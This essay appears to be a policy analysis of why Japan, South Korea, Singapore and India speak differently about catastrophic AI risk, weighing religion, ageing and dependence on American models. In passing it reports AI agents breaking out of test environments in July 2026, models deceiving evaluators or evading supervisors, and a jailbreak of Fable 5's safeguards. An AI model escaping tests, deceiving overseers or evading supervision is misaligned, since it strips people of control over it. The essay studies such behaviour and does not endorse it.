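The anthropologist Beth Singler argues, in Geraci and Robinson's summary, that anxiety is at the root of both the hope and the fear that people attach to AI. An episode on the internet forum LessWrong fits her argument well. In 2010 a member suggested that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it. This distressed some readers, and the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, banned the subject. Others pointed out that the idea resembled Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God in case hell exists. People who reject religion can evidently reinvent parts of it, but this fear does not appear in the extinction statement that scientists signed in 2023.

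### Is extinction an apocalypse?

Geraci's comparison explains hopes for AI much better than fears of it, since Moravec and Kurzweil were promising eternal life. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, an excerpt from his book on India and the United States, Geraci describes apocalyptic believers as fundamentally optimistic, because they expect a better world to follow the end of this one. He therefore calls Hollywood's disaster films "eschatological" (about the end of times) rather than apocalyptic. The same applies to extinction by AI, since it offers no salvation.

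Thelot finds a closer match by dividing the religious story into six stages: a flawed world, a prophecy, a period of suffering, a threat to human survival, an intervention and a utopia. To find all six in AI, he combines the threat described by people who fear superintelligence with the utopia described by people who want to build it. His comparison best fits the people who believe both, expecting abundance from an AI that shares human values and death from one that does not.

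Thelot's stages are also general enough to fit events that have nothing to do with religion. Smallpox was a flaw in the world, doctors warned of it, epidemics killed millions, a vaccination campaign intervened, and people now live without the disease. His own secular example is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second, and the fact that it fits the stages would be a poor reason to ignore it.

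He also mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 failed predictions of the end of the world. The list is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have learned the date by revelation, but it is less useful for estimating the odds of extinction, because if a prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it.

### How ages end in Hindu and Buddhist tradition

Hindu texts describe four ages of declining virtue. The present one, the Kali Yuga, is the last and worst. At its end Kalki, the tenth incarnation of the god Vishnu, arrives on a white horse with a sword, destroys the wicked and opens a new golden age, the Satya Yuga. By the traditional count the Kali Yuga lasts 432,000 years and began in 3102 BCE, so in 2026 there were still

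432,000 − 5,127 ≈ 427,000 years

to go. Not every Hindu movement is so patient. The Brahma Kumaris, founded in the 1930s, teach a cycle of only 5,000 years and have long expected the present world to end soon.

In Buddhist tradition, people gradually lose the Buddha's teaching, or law. Many in Japan believed that the final age of the law, *mappō*, had begun in 1052, and this belief helped new schools of Buddhism to spread. One early text describes human lives shrinking to ten years, followed by a week in which people mistake one another for wild animals and kill each other. Those who hid from the killing come out and resolve to behave better, and in the distant future a new Buddha, Maitreya, restores the teaching. Some believers thought he would come sooner, and around 900 the Korean ruler Gung Ye claimed to be him.

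| | How the age ends | What follows | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book of Revelation | God defeats evil | A permanent new heaven and earth | Soon |
| Kali Yuga | Kalki destroys the wicked | A golden age, which declines in its turn | In about 427,000 years, by the traditional count |
| Decline of the law | People lose the teaching | Maitreya restores it, and people later lose it again | Up to billions of years |
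| Extinction by AI | Machines kill everyone or leave people unable to survive | No people | Within decades, in the usual warnings |

A cyclical ending is less final than the Christian one, so someone who expects another golden age may find any particular disaster less alarming. But in all three religious endings some people survive or live again, whereas extinction by AI would leave no one. A Christian who trusts Revelation therefore has as much reason as a Hindu to doubt that AI will wipe out humanity. If people took their view of AI from scripture, devout Christians should be among those least worried about extinction.

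Asia has also had modern movements that expected the end soon. The best known is Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, mixed Buddhist and Hindu ideas with Armageddon, which he took from Revelation, and with the prophecies of Nostradamus. Aum shows that thousands of Japanese people could accept an imminent end, but its borrowings make it weak evidence of a purely native tradition. Ōmoto is better evidence because it borrowed less and grew mainly out of Shinto and folk belief. Its founder, a poor Japanese widow named Deguchi Nao, began to announce in 1892 that a god would tear down the world and rebuild it.

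South Korea should not be counted as non-Christian in this comparison. More than a quarter of its people are Christian, and in 1992 a Korean church, the Dami Mission, drew international attention by predicting that Christ would take believers to heaven on 28 October.

### Rebellious machines in Asian fiction

India and Japan both have old stories about tools that attack their owners. In a Hindu myth, the god Shiva grants the demon Bhasmasura the power to burn anyone to ashes by touching their head, and the demon immediately tries it on Shiva. Centuries-old Japanese picture scrolls show household tools coming to life and taking revenge on the people who threw them away. Belief in spirits can make objects frightening, though commentators often cite it to explain Japanese comfort with robots.

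Modern films are closer to what AI researchers worry about. In the Tamil film *Enthiran* (2010), known in Hindi as *Robot*, a rival scientist reprograms a humanoid robot, which then builds an army of copies of itself. The villain of *Ra.One* (2011), whose name is a pun on Ravana, the demon king of the *Ramayana*, escapes from a video game to hunt the player who beat him. In the Japanese film *AI Collapse* (2020), a medical system the whole country depends on starts deciding who should live and who should die. Japanese writers had other reasons to imagine mass destruction, including earthquakes and atomic bombs. *Godzilla* came out in 1954, nine years after the bombing of Hiroshima.

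Some of this fiction mixes Asian and Western sources. *Kalki and Cosmopolitanism* (2024) finds that Kevin Missal's Indian novels about Kalki combine elements of the *Kalki Purana*, a Hindu scripture, with elements of *Star Wars* and *Terminator 2*. According to Kuppa and Patel, two American Hindus who reviewed Geraci's book, he heard the idea that "Kalki is AI" during his research, in connection with holy men in northern India, and a café owner in the south said something similar. Anyone who believes this has placed AI in a Hindu tradition about the end of an age, without relying on the Book of Revelation.

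The reviewers also doubted that Christian vocabulary suits Hindu beliefs. Padma Kuppa found terms such as resurrection and perfection "difficult, awkward and oppressive", and Suril Patel noted that preserving a mind for ever by uploading it seems to conflict with rebirth and the hope of release from it. Patel still expected many Hindus in the technology industry to adapt. A researcher who looks for salvation in the Christian sense may miss what Indians hope for or fear.

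### What people said about stories of AI at war

Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, asked members of the public about such stories. Between December 2022 and January 2023 the polling company YouGov surveyed 508 people in France, 510 in India, 508 in Japan and 511 in the United States. Respondents read descriptions of four kinds of story, which the researchers had adapted from a catalogue of mostly Western works:

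- dominance, in which AI produces smarter weapons that can attack or protect people
- uprising, in which a malevolent superintelligence overthrows its creators
- alienation, in which AI raises questions about what it means to be human
- gratification, in which AI becomes a friend, guardian or servant.

Most respondents in all four countries knew these stories. Dominance had the most influence on people's thinking in every country. Uprising came second except in Japan, where 34% said that none of the four stories had influenced them most, compared with 9% in India.

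The researchers then asked whether the list left out anything people had seen in their own country's media. More than a quarter of Indian respondents named works of popular culture, mostly Indian films such as *Enthiran* and *Ra.One*. Some Japanese respondents mentioned *AI Collapse* or anime in general, but 43% of the Japanese sample said they did not know. Respondents also worried about malicious people and unreliable machines. Bode and colleagues conclude that the *Terminator* image may be less influential than many assume.

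The link between fiction and views on policy is weaker. In India, 57% of respondents said fiction had influenced their views on regulating such technologies, as did 51% in the United States, while 51% in Japan were unsure. In France 39% said it had, although the paper's conclusion describes this as most French respondents. When asked to explain the influence, 76% in Japan, 58% in France, 50% in India and 42% in the United States said they did not know. In every country, most people who gave reasons favoured regulation, and only one of the 510 Indians clearly opposed it.

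These results are good evidence against the claim that stories of rebellious machines are unknown or meaningless in Asia. They don't show where the stories came from, since an Indian who knows the uprising story may have learned it from *The Terminator*. The Indian questionnaire was in English, so it probably reached people who see more American films than most Indians do. People can also want rules for autonomous weapons without ever having thought about extinction.

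### What would show descent?

Two stories can be alike because one writer copied the other, both copied a third, or both faced the same problem. Scholars who compare manuscripts look for shared mistakes, since two scribes are unlikely to make the same odd error independently. For AI, the equivalent would be a religious detail that the technical argument does not depend on. The resurrection of the dead in Moravec and Kurzweil is one such detail, and it makes a religious origin for their hopes plausible. The extinction argument has fewer such details. It depends on a very capable system, an objective that conflicts with human survival, and people who fail to stop the system.

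A record of who read whom would be even better evidence. Blackwell's synopsis of *Futures of Artificial Intelligence*, Geraci's book on the two countries, describes such a case in the other direction. Transhumanism, the belief that technology can free people from their biological limits, reached India from abroad, and scientists and futurists there adapted it to Hindu values. AI & Faith reports that Geraci based an earlier book on five months of interviews with scientists and engineers in Bangalore, so he could ask them directly about their beliefs.

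The fear of machines taking over can be traced at least partly to biology. In a 1951 talk, the mathematician Alan Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Butler had taken the idea from Darwin, reasoning that machines might evolve as animals do. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would start an "intelligence explosion". Geraci and Robinson include Good among the forerunners of Apocalyptic AI and note that he advised readers to take science fiction seriously. Christian ideas may have reached these men through fiction or upbringing, but that claim would need evidence.

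A rough comparison of countries does not support the idea that the fear comes from Christianity either. If it did, the more Christian Asian countries should be more worried. About 28% of South Koreans and 19% of Singaporeans are Christian, compared with roughly 2% of Indians and 1% of Japanese. In the Google poll, however, Japan, the least Christian of the four, was the only one where more people leaned towards concern about AI than towards excitement. Four countries are too few to settle anything, and the poll did not ask about extinction. The fear may also have Christian origins but now spread through Hollywood, in which case exposure to American films would matter more than a country's religion.

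Ali (2019), in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk,” or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*, objects to Geraci's account for a different reason. Geraci writes of "our traditionally religious concerns", which Ali argues presents a Western experience as universal. Ali thinks race and colonialism should be central to the explanation. The paper describes the people who promote Apocalyptic AI as mostly white, male and Western, and suggests that talk of existential risk may be a way to defend white dominance when others challenge it, though Ali allows that the strategy may be merely rhetorical. Ali's point about who dominates the debate is fair, but the claim about motive needs more evidence, and it fits poorly with the fact that Chinese, Japanese and Korean scientists have also warned of catastrophe.

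### Does the origin of a belief matter?

Even if the fear did come from Revelation, concluding that it is false would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by its origin instead of the reasons for it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because of experiments.

The origin of a belief does matter when people have no independent evidence for it. A thermometer stuck at 40°C shows a fever whether or not the patient has one. A nurse who knows it is stuck should ignore the reading, but she can't conclude that the patient is well. Similarly, if some people would fear AI extinction whether or not the danger were real, their fear is not evidence for or against the danger.

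Suppose a woman puts the chance of extinction at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. She then hears that many AI researchers fear it, and she thinks such fear three times as likely if the danger is real. Her odds become

(1 ÷ 19) × 3 = 3 ÷ 19,

or about 14%. If she later learns that the researchers' upbringing would have frightened them in either case, the factor of three falls to one and she should return to 5%. The discovery has cancelled the support she took from their opinion, but it gives her no reason to go below her starting point. The numbers are invented, but the same holds for any others.

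How much is left after that depends on the evidence that does not come from anyone's upbringing. There is now a good deal of such evidence that AI systems exceed their limits. The agents that left their test environments in July 2026 produced records that an engineer of any religion could check, and leaders in Japan and Singapore spoke of loss of control only after incidents of this kind. The evidence that a future system could and would kill everyone is mostly extrapolation and argument. People could fill the gaps with a familiar story, which could, for example, make one sudden and total catastrophe seem more natural than a series of smaller ones. Thelot's suspicion is most useful here, as a reason to ask people what evidence would change their minds.

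Much of the technical case for fearing AI does not depend on the Western ideas Krikke criticises, as his article illustrates. He argues that Western thinkers since Descartes have treated intelligence as a property of an individual mind and wrongly inferred that a clever machine must have a will and a wish to dominate. Chinese and Indian thinkers, he says, saw intelligence as tied to relationships and context. But he accepts that some models appear to deceive their evaluators or get round constraints. Like safety researchers, he explains this as optimisation, the search for whatever scores highest. A system can evade its supervisors because evasion scores well, without wanting anything in the human sense. Krikke also calls for compulsory outside audits, reports on large training runs and legal liability for developers, which many people who fear loss of control would support.

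If fear of AI is suspect because it has religious origins, so is calm that has them. If someone in Kyoto or Chennai feels calm about AI because of Shinto or a belief that the ages of the world repeat, that calm is no better evidence that AI is safe than a fear rooted in Christianity is evidence that it is dangerous. Kurzweil's confidence that technology will defeat death should be treated with the same caution, and unlike the fear of extinction, it closely resembles the religious promise of eternal life.

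## Does an ageing population favour automation over caution?

Ageing gives Japan and South Korea a strong reason to automate, and the Japanese government cites its shrinking population as a reason the country needs AI. Ageing is a much weaker explanation for why these governments used to say so little about catastrophic risk. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Japan's official account of AI's dangers changed a great deal while its demographic outlook stayed the same. India, which has a shortage of jobs rather than workers, also puts growth first.

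### Shrinking and growing workforces

The total fertility rate is the number of children an average woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. Without migration, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to stay the same size. Japan's rate fell to 1.14 in 2025, and its 671,236 births were the fewest since records began in 1899, according to the Nippon.com article *Baby Decline*. Deaths exceeded births by 918,253. In 2023, a state research institute had projected about 749,000 births for 2025, according to Japan Today's *Japan births, fertility rate at record lows in 2025*. The actual number was about 10% lower.

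South Korea's fertility rate is lower still but rising. It was 0.8 in 2025 (The Korea Times, *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025*, 2026) and 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026 (The Korea Times, *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record*, 2026). Deaths still outnumbered births by 15,957 in that quarter (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Births jump at record pace, putting fertility rate back in 0.9 range*). A child born in 2026 will turn 21 in 2047, so the recovery cannot ease employers' labour shortages before then.

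| | Japan | South Korea | Singapore | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertility rate | 1.14 (2025) | 0.8 (2025) | 0.97 (2024) | About 1.9 (2023) |
| People aged 15 to 64 | 75 million in 2020; 45 million projected for 2070 | 37 million in 2022; 17 million projected for 2072 | Ageing citizens, with many migrant workers | Still growing |

Official forecasts of labour shortages vary a lot by occupation. Japan's economy ministry estimated in 2025 that by 2040 the country would be short of about 3.3 million people who can put AI and robots to use, but would have about 2.1 million too many clerical workers. The health ministry expects Japan to need about 570,000 more care workers in 2040 than it had in 2022. In South Korea, the state employment information service estimated in 2025 that the economy would need another 821,000 workers by 2033 to grow as forecast.

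India is short of jobs rather than workers. Its government's *Economic Survey* for 2023–24 estimated that the country had to create nearly 8 million jobs a year outside farming until 2030. Singapore has a very low birth rate but fills many jobs with migrants, who make up more than a third of its workforce.

### Why scarce workers lead to robots

*Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) explains how ageing encourages firms to buy robots. Workers up to about 55 do most of the physical work in factories, while older workers are more often in services and support. As a population ages, the younger workers become relatively scarce and their wages rise. Inventors also have more reason to develop machines that can replace them.

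Suppose a factory worker earns *W* an hour, a robot costs *P* an hour, and the worker gets *A* times as much done as the robot. The firm saves money by using the robot when

*W* ÷ *A* > *P*.

In a hypothetical example, a welder earns $30 an hour and works 1.5 times as fast as a robot that costs $22 an hour. The welder does an hour of the robot's work for $20, so the firm keeps the welder. If a shortage of welders raises the wage to $36, the same work costs $24 and the firm buys the robot. A rise in wages can therefore lead to automation even if the robot has not improved.

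Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the idea on 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing as the expected change, from 1990 to 2025, in the ratio of older workers to those aged 21 to 55. In their main estimate, a country where this ratio rose by an extra 20 percentage points added about

0.73 × 0.20 × 21 years ≈ 3

more robots per thousand industrial workers over the period. That was roughly the difference in ageing between Germany and the United States, and it accounts for about half the gap between them in robot adoption. Ageing alone explained about 35% of the variation between countries. The paper's introduction also gives a figure of "close to a half", which seems to come from a calculation that includes regional differences.

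Countries that age quickly may differ in other ways, so the researchers took account of income, schooling and population. They found a similar effect when they predicted ageing from birth rates decades earlier, which the robots of the 1990s could not have affected. Allowing for the robots each country already had and the size of its manufacturing sector reduced the estimate by about a fifth. The result did not depend on South Korea, which was ageing fastest and adding the most robots.

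Acemoglu and Restrepo's research is good evidence that ageing leads to factory automation, but weaker evidence about AI in Japan. They left Japan out of their robot data because the industry's statisticians had changed what they counted as a robot there. They also found no similar effect of ageing on the use of computers. The effect they did find depended on the mix of ages in a population, whereas politicians usually talk about the population's size.

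The model may even imply that ageing discourages automation of office work. If older workers do most of the support tasks, an ageing workforce has relatively more people to do them, so firms have less reason to automate those tasks. Ageing would then give firms more reason to adopt welding robots than AI agents that write letters. A country whose whole workforce is shrinking might still want both, but this study does not show that it would.

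### Robot density

South Korea had 1,066 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in the latest count, the most in the world, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026). Singapore came second with 873 and Japan fourth with 452, compared with a world average of 152.

Small changes in these rankings mean little. The federation previously reported, in *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*, that South Korea had 1,220 robots per 10,000 employees in 2024. Its latest figure is about an eighth lower. Korean factories are unlikely to have removed that many robots within a year, so the drop probably owes more to how the federation counted robots or workers. China's figure fell from 470 for 2023 to 193 in the latest count, which uses employment data from a national census.

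Robot density, the number of robots per factory worker, depends on a country's industries as well as the age of its population. South Korea has large electronics and car industries, which buy the most robots. Singapore has so few factory workers that a modest number of robots produces a high density. Its migrant workers should weaken the incentive to automate, but it still ranks far above Japan.

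New robot purchases fit the ageing explanation less well than robot density does. In 2025, installations fell by 19% in Japan to 36,219 and by 1% in South Korea to about 30,000, but rose by 15% in India to almost 10,500, according to InfoCom's *Στα 5 εκατ. τα βιομηχανικά ρομπότ που λειτουργούσαν παγκοσμίως το 2025* (2026). India's installations have grown by an average of 27% a year since 2020. One year of sales isn't enough to refute a trend measured over two decades, and India still buys few robots for its size. But its manufacturers evidently have reasons to automate other than a shortage of workers.

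Having many factory robots does not put a country at the frontier of AI. Chea (2025) reports in *Korea tops robot charts. But why can't it keep the lead?* that most Korean robots are traditional industrial machines. Of the companies that unveiled new humanoid robots between 2022 and February 2025, 40 were Chinese and one was Korean.

### Population decline in AI strategies

Japan's first AI Basic Plan, from December 2025, describes AI as a possible solution to three long-standing problems: population decline, low domestic investment and stagnant wages. It argues that Japan should lead the world in using AI because it has so many social problems, starting with labour shortages outside the big cities. It also says local governments will need AI to keep services going with fewer people and ageing infrastructure. When ministers approved the plan, Yoshimasa Hayashi, then the internal affairs minister,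 listed relief from labour shortages among AI's benefits, according to the minutes of the meeting.

In slides from July 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office said the working-age population outside Tokyo had fallen by about 15 million, or a fifth, in 30 years. It also said AI, robots and self-driving vehicles could cut working hours by 17.2%, which it equated with about 12 million workers. Comparing the two figures is a misleading way to judge how much of the loss technology could offset. The 12 million is 17.2% of about 70 million workers across the whole country, so it includes hours saved in Tokyo offices, which would not help a nursing home in the north that cannot find a carer.

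South Korea's government made a similar argument in its economic growth strategy of August 2025, which presented a nationwide shift to AI as the way to reverse the fall in growth caused by a shrinking population. But when Korean officials explained in September and October 2026 why the country would not slow down, they emphasised reasons that do not depend on demographics, such as the American lead, new markets and dependence on foreign models.

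### Workers who object

Workers may oppose automation even when labour is scarce. Susanne Bieller, general secretary of the International Federation of Robotics, told Chea that Korea's unions were strong and that employers should persuade them that automation supports their members. She represents an industry that sells robots, so she has an interest in describing opposition as a misunderstanding, but unions can also object to plans they understand. In January 2026, after Hyundai Motor showed a humanoid robot it intended to use in factories, its union declared that none would enter the workplace without an agreement between labour and management.

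The Bank of Korea reported in October 2025 that young Koreans aged 15 to 29 had lost about 211,000 jobs in three years, almost all in the industries most exposed to AI, while employment among people in their fifties had grown. Employers may have cut junior posts for reasons other than AI, but the losses show how a country can run short of workers overall while its graduates struggle to find a first job. Japan forecasts a similar mismatch, with too many clerks and too few carers.

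Japanese officials have begun to take these concerns more seriously. In a July 2026 draft of the revised Basic Plan, they named effects on jobs and greater inequality as dangers that grow with AI agents, and promised to study which work AI would replace and which it would support.

This resistance mostly concerns present harms. A union that wins the right to negotiate over humanoid robots has protected its members' jobs, but the agreement will not cover whether a laboratory abroad can control its next model. Workers' resistance could still help with oversight if they insist that a person stays beside the machine and can stop it.

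### Does wanting automation mean neglecting catastrophe?

A government can use automation to cope with an ageing population without ignoring catastrophic risk. A care robot can lift patients safely without being able to find flaws in operating systems or train other models, so a health minister could subsidise such robots and also support strict tests for frontier AI. Automation and caution conflict more over general-purpose AI agents, which could replace many kinds of worker but are also the kind of system that exceeded its limits in July 2026. Japanese officials expect agents as well as robots to help with the labour shortage.

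Officials cited population decline in both of Japan's plans, but the risks they listed changed. In December 2025 they listed risks such as false answers, discrimination, disinformation, job losses and cyberattacks. By July they had added attacks that an AI agent plans and carries out by itself, large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions, and terrorists using chemical, biological or nuclear materials. Demography cannot explain this change, since the population had barely changed in seven months. The arrival of Claude Mythos Preview explains it much better. Even in December, officials had said they would immediately double the staff of the AI Safety Institute, using the much larger British institute as their benchmark (Basic Plan).

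The comparison between countries also counts against the ageing explanation. South Korea's science ministry proposed to spend 0.3% of its AI budget on safety, and India assigned 0.2% of its AI mission to it, although South Korea is running out of young workers and India has more than it can employ. Singapore is ageing too, yet its prime minister was the only one of the four leaders to sign the September call for control of frontier models. A comparison of four countries cannot rule out some influence from ageing, and India may have reached a similar policy for different reasons. But a country can put growth first without an ageing population, and an ageing population does not prevent a government from speaking about loss of control.

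Ageing could still weaken caution, because human supervision takes labour. Suppose an AI agent does a job that would take a clerk 60 minutes, and someone spends 20 minutes checking its work. Dropping the check raises the time saved from 40 minutes to 60. The scarcer workers are, the more those 20 minutes are worth. A manager who is very short of staff might stop checking without having any view about catastrophic risk.

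However, a shortage of workers also makes it more dangerous to lose control of an AI system. If a hospital has replaced its clerks with an AI agent and then has to switch the agent off, it may have nobody left who can do the work by hand. A government that expects AI to fill millions of jobs therefore has more reason to pay for tests, shutdown mechanisms and trained backup staff than one that uses AI only for convenience.

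Japan's revised plan describes several ways of dividing responsibility between people and machines. People can take part directly in each task, let AI carry out tasks while they design and monitor the overall process, or use AI as a tool and make the decisions themselves. The second approach takes the least labour, so it will appeal most to employers who cannot find staff, but it also leaves people the least time to notice that an agent has gone beyond its instructions.

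## Is the difference cultural or structural?

Structural conditions explain most of what the four governments have done about advanced AI, such as paying for domestic models and refusing to slow down. They explain less well what ministers say about loss of control, because that changed during 2026 while most of those conditions stayed the same. Attitudes to robots, religion and ageing explain little of either.

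### Five structural explanations

None of the four countries has a frontier AI developer. Their officials have little authority over foreign developers, so they mostly write rules for the banks and hospitals that use those developers' products.

Countries that are behind in AI also want to catch up, as officials in Seoul and Delhi have argued. This gives their governments a reason to oppose a slowdown, but no reason to think AI is safe.

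Reliance on American models gives officials two worries, that a model will misbehave and that their country will lose access to it. The second is more familiar because governments have long dealt with losing access to oil, chips or weapons.

The choice of ministry may matter too, because a ministry that has to deliver growth may be slow to look for reasons to restrain it. South Korea's science ministry spends the AI budget and also enforces the AI Basic Act. MeitY runs India's AI mission and drafts its AI rules, and Singapore's IMDA both develops the industry and writes guidance for it. In 2021 Japan's economy ministry, citing industry opinion, judged binding rules for AI in general unnecessary for the time being.

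Finally, a small network of people wrote most of the literature on catastrophic risk, and they wrote it in English. Officials who work in another language receive it late. For example, the Korean edition of the 2025 International AI Safety Report appeared about 14 months after the original.

### The access restriction of June 2026

The risk of relying on American models became concrete within ten days in June. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to Claude Mythos to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. They included the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions, according to Jiji Press' *Японское правительство и банки получили доступ к ИИ-модели Anthropic «Мифос»* (2026). Tokyo had asked Washington for this access. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) lists the Korea Internet & Security Agency, SK Telecom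 and Samsung Electronics among the few South Korean recipients. They joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme that lets vetted institutions use the model to find flaws in their software. A few Indian organisations had just joined too.

On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and had been released to the public three days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company responded by switching both models off for all customers. Its older models stayed available. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls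 the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The official letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the technique it had seen found only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, and outsiders had little evidence to check the claim against. Nam cites a report by the news site Semafor that the American government feared a group linked to China had gained access. According to Seoul Shinmun, the Washington Post reported that a South Korean carrier with suspected links to China had been using Mythos. All three of the country's carriers denied any such links.

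The South Korean government reacted cautiously at first. The science ministry said it was checking the facts and discussing its response under the Office of National Security. Ha Jung-woo, who was out of government at the time, wrote on Facebook that such incidents could happen at any time and that Korea needed its own capabilities. Lim Jong-in, a professor of cybersecurity at Korea University, told Nam that Korea should use its strength in chip manufacturing to secure a place among Washington's trusted partners.

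The Japanese finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the United States should explain itself. ABC Color's *Japón pide explicaciones a EE.UU. por restricciones de uso de la IA* (2026) reports that she had also announced over the weekend that the rights of the Japanese government and some financial institutions, which rested on an agreement with the US Treasury, had not changed. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that it had disabled both models for everyone. Perhaps Japan kept access to the older Mythos Preview, or kept a right it temporarily could not use.

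Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, asked in Washington for an assurance against abrupt cutoffs, without which India could not build such models into its public digital systems (ANI, *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability*, 2026). The government was already seeking a much larger budget for the next phase of the IndiaAI Mission (Das and Aryan, *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*, 2026). Officials also began work on a strategy for domestically controlled infrastructure (Kumar, *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*).

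The ban lasted 18 days. On 26 June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). These were about 100 American organisations. He lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026).

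Its effects on policy lasted longer. On 16 July Bae, the South Korean science minister, promised a Korean model for cybersecurity by the end of the year, but admitted that the country's sovereign AI was not yet good enough to deal with the threat (The Korea Times, *Korea to launch sovereign AI for cybersecurity this year*, 2026). When Ha returned to government in August, he repeated his case for a Korean frontier model at his first press conference (Nam, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, 2026). Companies also saw an opportunity. While the ban was still in force, the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI and a company in Beijing each launched a model as an alternative to the American ones (Constantin, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*, 2026).

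Some doubted that dependent countries should build their own frontier models. Lim expected the leading models to be extremely difficult to replace. In India, Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani and Tata Consultancy Services chairman N. Chandrasekaran have argued for concentrating on applications instead (Outlook Business' *US Blocks Foreign Access to Advanced AI Models*). Paras Chopra, who founded an Indian AI research lab, called building a model like Fable "a compute and funding game" in which India has far fewer chips than the American labs (Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate*).

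The argument was about control, but hardly anyone in it meant control over an AI system's behaviour. Pratyush Kumar, who runs the Indian developer Sarvam AI, warned against depending on technology with "external control loops", by which he meant control by foreign governments and suppliers. The argument is good evidence that reliance on foreign technology directs officials' attention to access, but it doesn't show that they would otherwise have thought about AI that escapes supervision.

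### What each explanation predicts

The cultural explanation has many versions, and the one in the table is that people in East Asian societies find loss of control less plausible, or less appropriate to discuss.

| Explanation | Among the four countries | During 2026 | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | Japan, South Korea and Singapore are alike | Little change | China is as quiet as its neighbours; the West stays worried |
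| No frontier developer | All four say little about loss of control | Little change | Countries with leading laboratories say most |
| Catching up | The most ambitious countries resist a slowdown most | Resistance survives the incidents | China resists too |
| Reliance on American models | Dependent countries worry about access | A jump after 12 June | Canada and Europe react in the same way |
| Industry ministries | Growth comes first wherever they are in charge | Change when security officials take over | The same pattern in the West |
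| A small English-language network | Singapore and India are ahead of Japan and South Korea | Change as contacts grow | China lags behind |

### Why Singapore is different

Grouping countries by Confucian culture wrongly predicts that Singapore would approach catastrophic risk as Japan and South Korea do. About three-quarters of Singapore's citizens are of Chinese descent, and writers who explain Asian politics by Confucian values usually group it with those two countries. But by 2025 Singapore had gathered scientists to work on loss of control, and its prime minister signed the September call, which Japan and South Korea did not sign.

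Two of the structural explanations also fail. Singapore, Japan and South Korea all lack a frontier developer, and in all three, ministries concerned with technology and industry do much of the work on AI, so neither condition can explain why one of the three differs from the others.

The wish to catch up varies between countries. Bae said in July that an international ranking had put South Korea third in AI and that he wanted it to be second. Singapore has no plan to train a frontier model, so mandatory tests for such models would barely affect its own companies. Japan is between the two. It subsidizes domestic AI heavily, and its prime minister is willing to talk about loss of control but not yet to sign. India's refusal to pause also fits this pattern. The wish to catch up is the best structural explanation of who resists restraint, though it relies partly on judging each country's ambition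 after the fact.

Singapore is at least as dependent on the United States as the others. On 16 November the American government announced that companies would need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries, because it saw a higher than normal risk that the chips would end up in China. The rule exempts big American cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft but not local operators (The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). In response, Josephine Teo promised to help legitimate businesses keep "trusted access" and stressed that Singapore enforces its laws (CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*). She raised the matter with a senior American official the next day (CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*). One would expect a dependent state to respond this way,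 but dependence had not stopped Singapore from backing the September call, which Washington did not support.

The English-language network explains Singapore's case quite well, since the government works in English and has hosted many of the researchers. It explains India's case badly, since senior officials there also work in English but set aside very little money for safety. Personal contact seems to matter more than language. But cause and effect are hard to separate, because Singapore's government invited the researchers, presumably after some of its officials had already begun to take the subject seriously.

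### What changed within months

Teo and Takaichi both used stronger language in the autumn of 2026 than their governments had the winter before, and India's IT ministry went from planning no AI law to preparing one. Japanese and Indian culture presumably did not change in that time. A fixed culture could still influence how a government responds to an event, but it cannot explain why the response came in 2026.

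The same argument counts against most of the structural explanations. No frontier laboratory opened in Tokyo or Delhi that year, the economic ministries kept their role, and the research literature was still mostly in English. However, there was new evidence about what AI systems do, and the dependence on America had become more visible.

These two changes came about a month apart, which helps to separate them, and each was followed by a matching kind of concern. The June ban cut off access to models but revealed little about whether AI could act on its own, since the stated worry was that people would misuse Fable 5. Officials responded with plans for sovereign AI. In July the laboratories disclosed that their agents had broken out of tests. This did not affect anyone's access, and the statements about loss of control followed between September and November.

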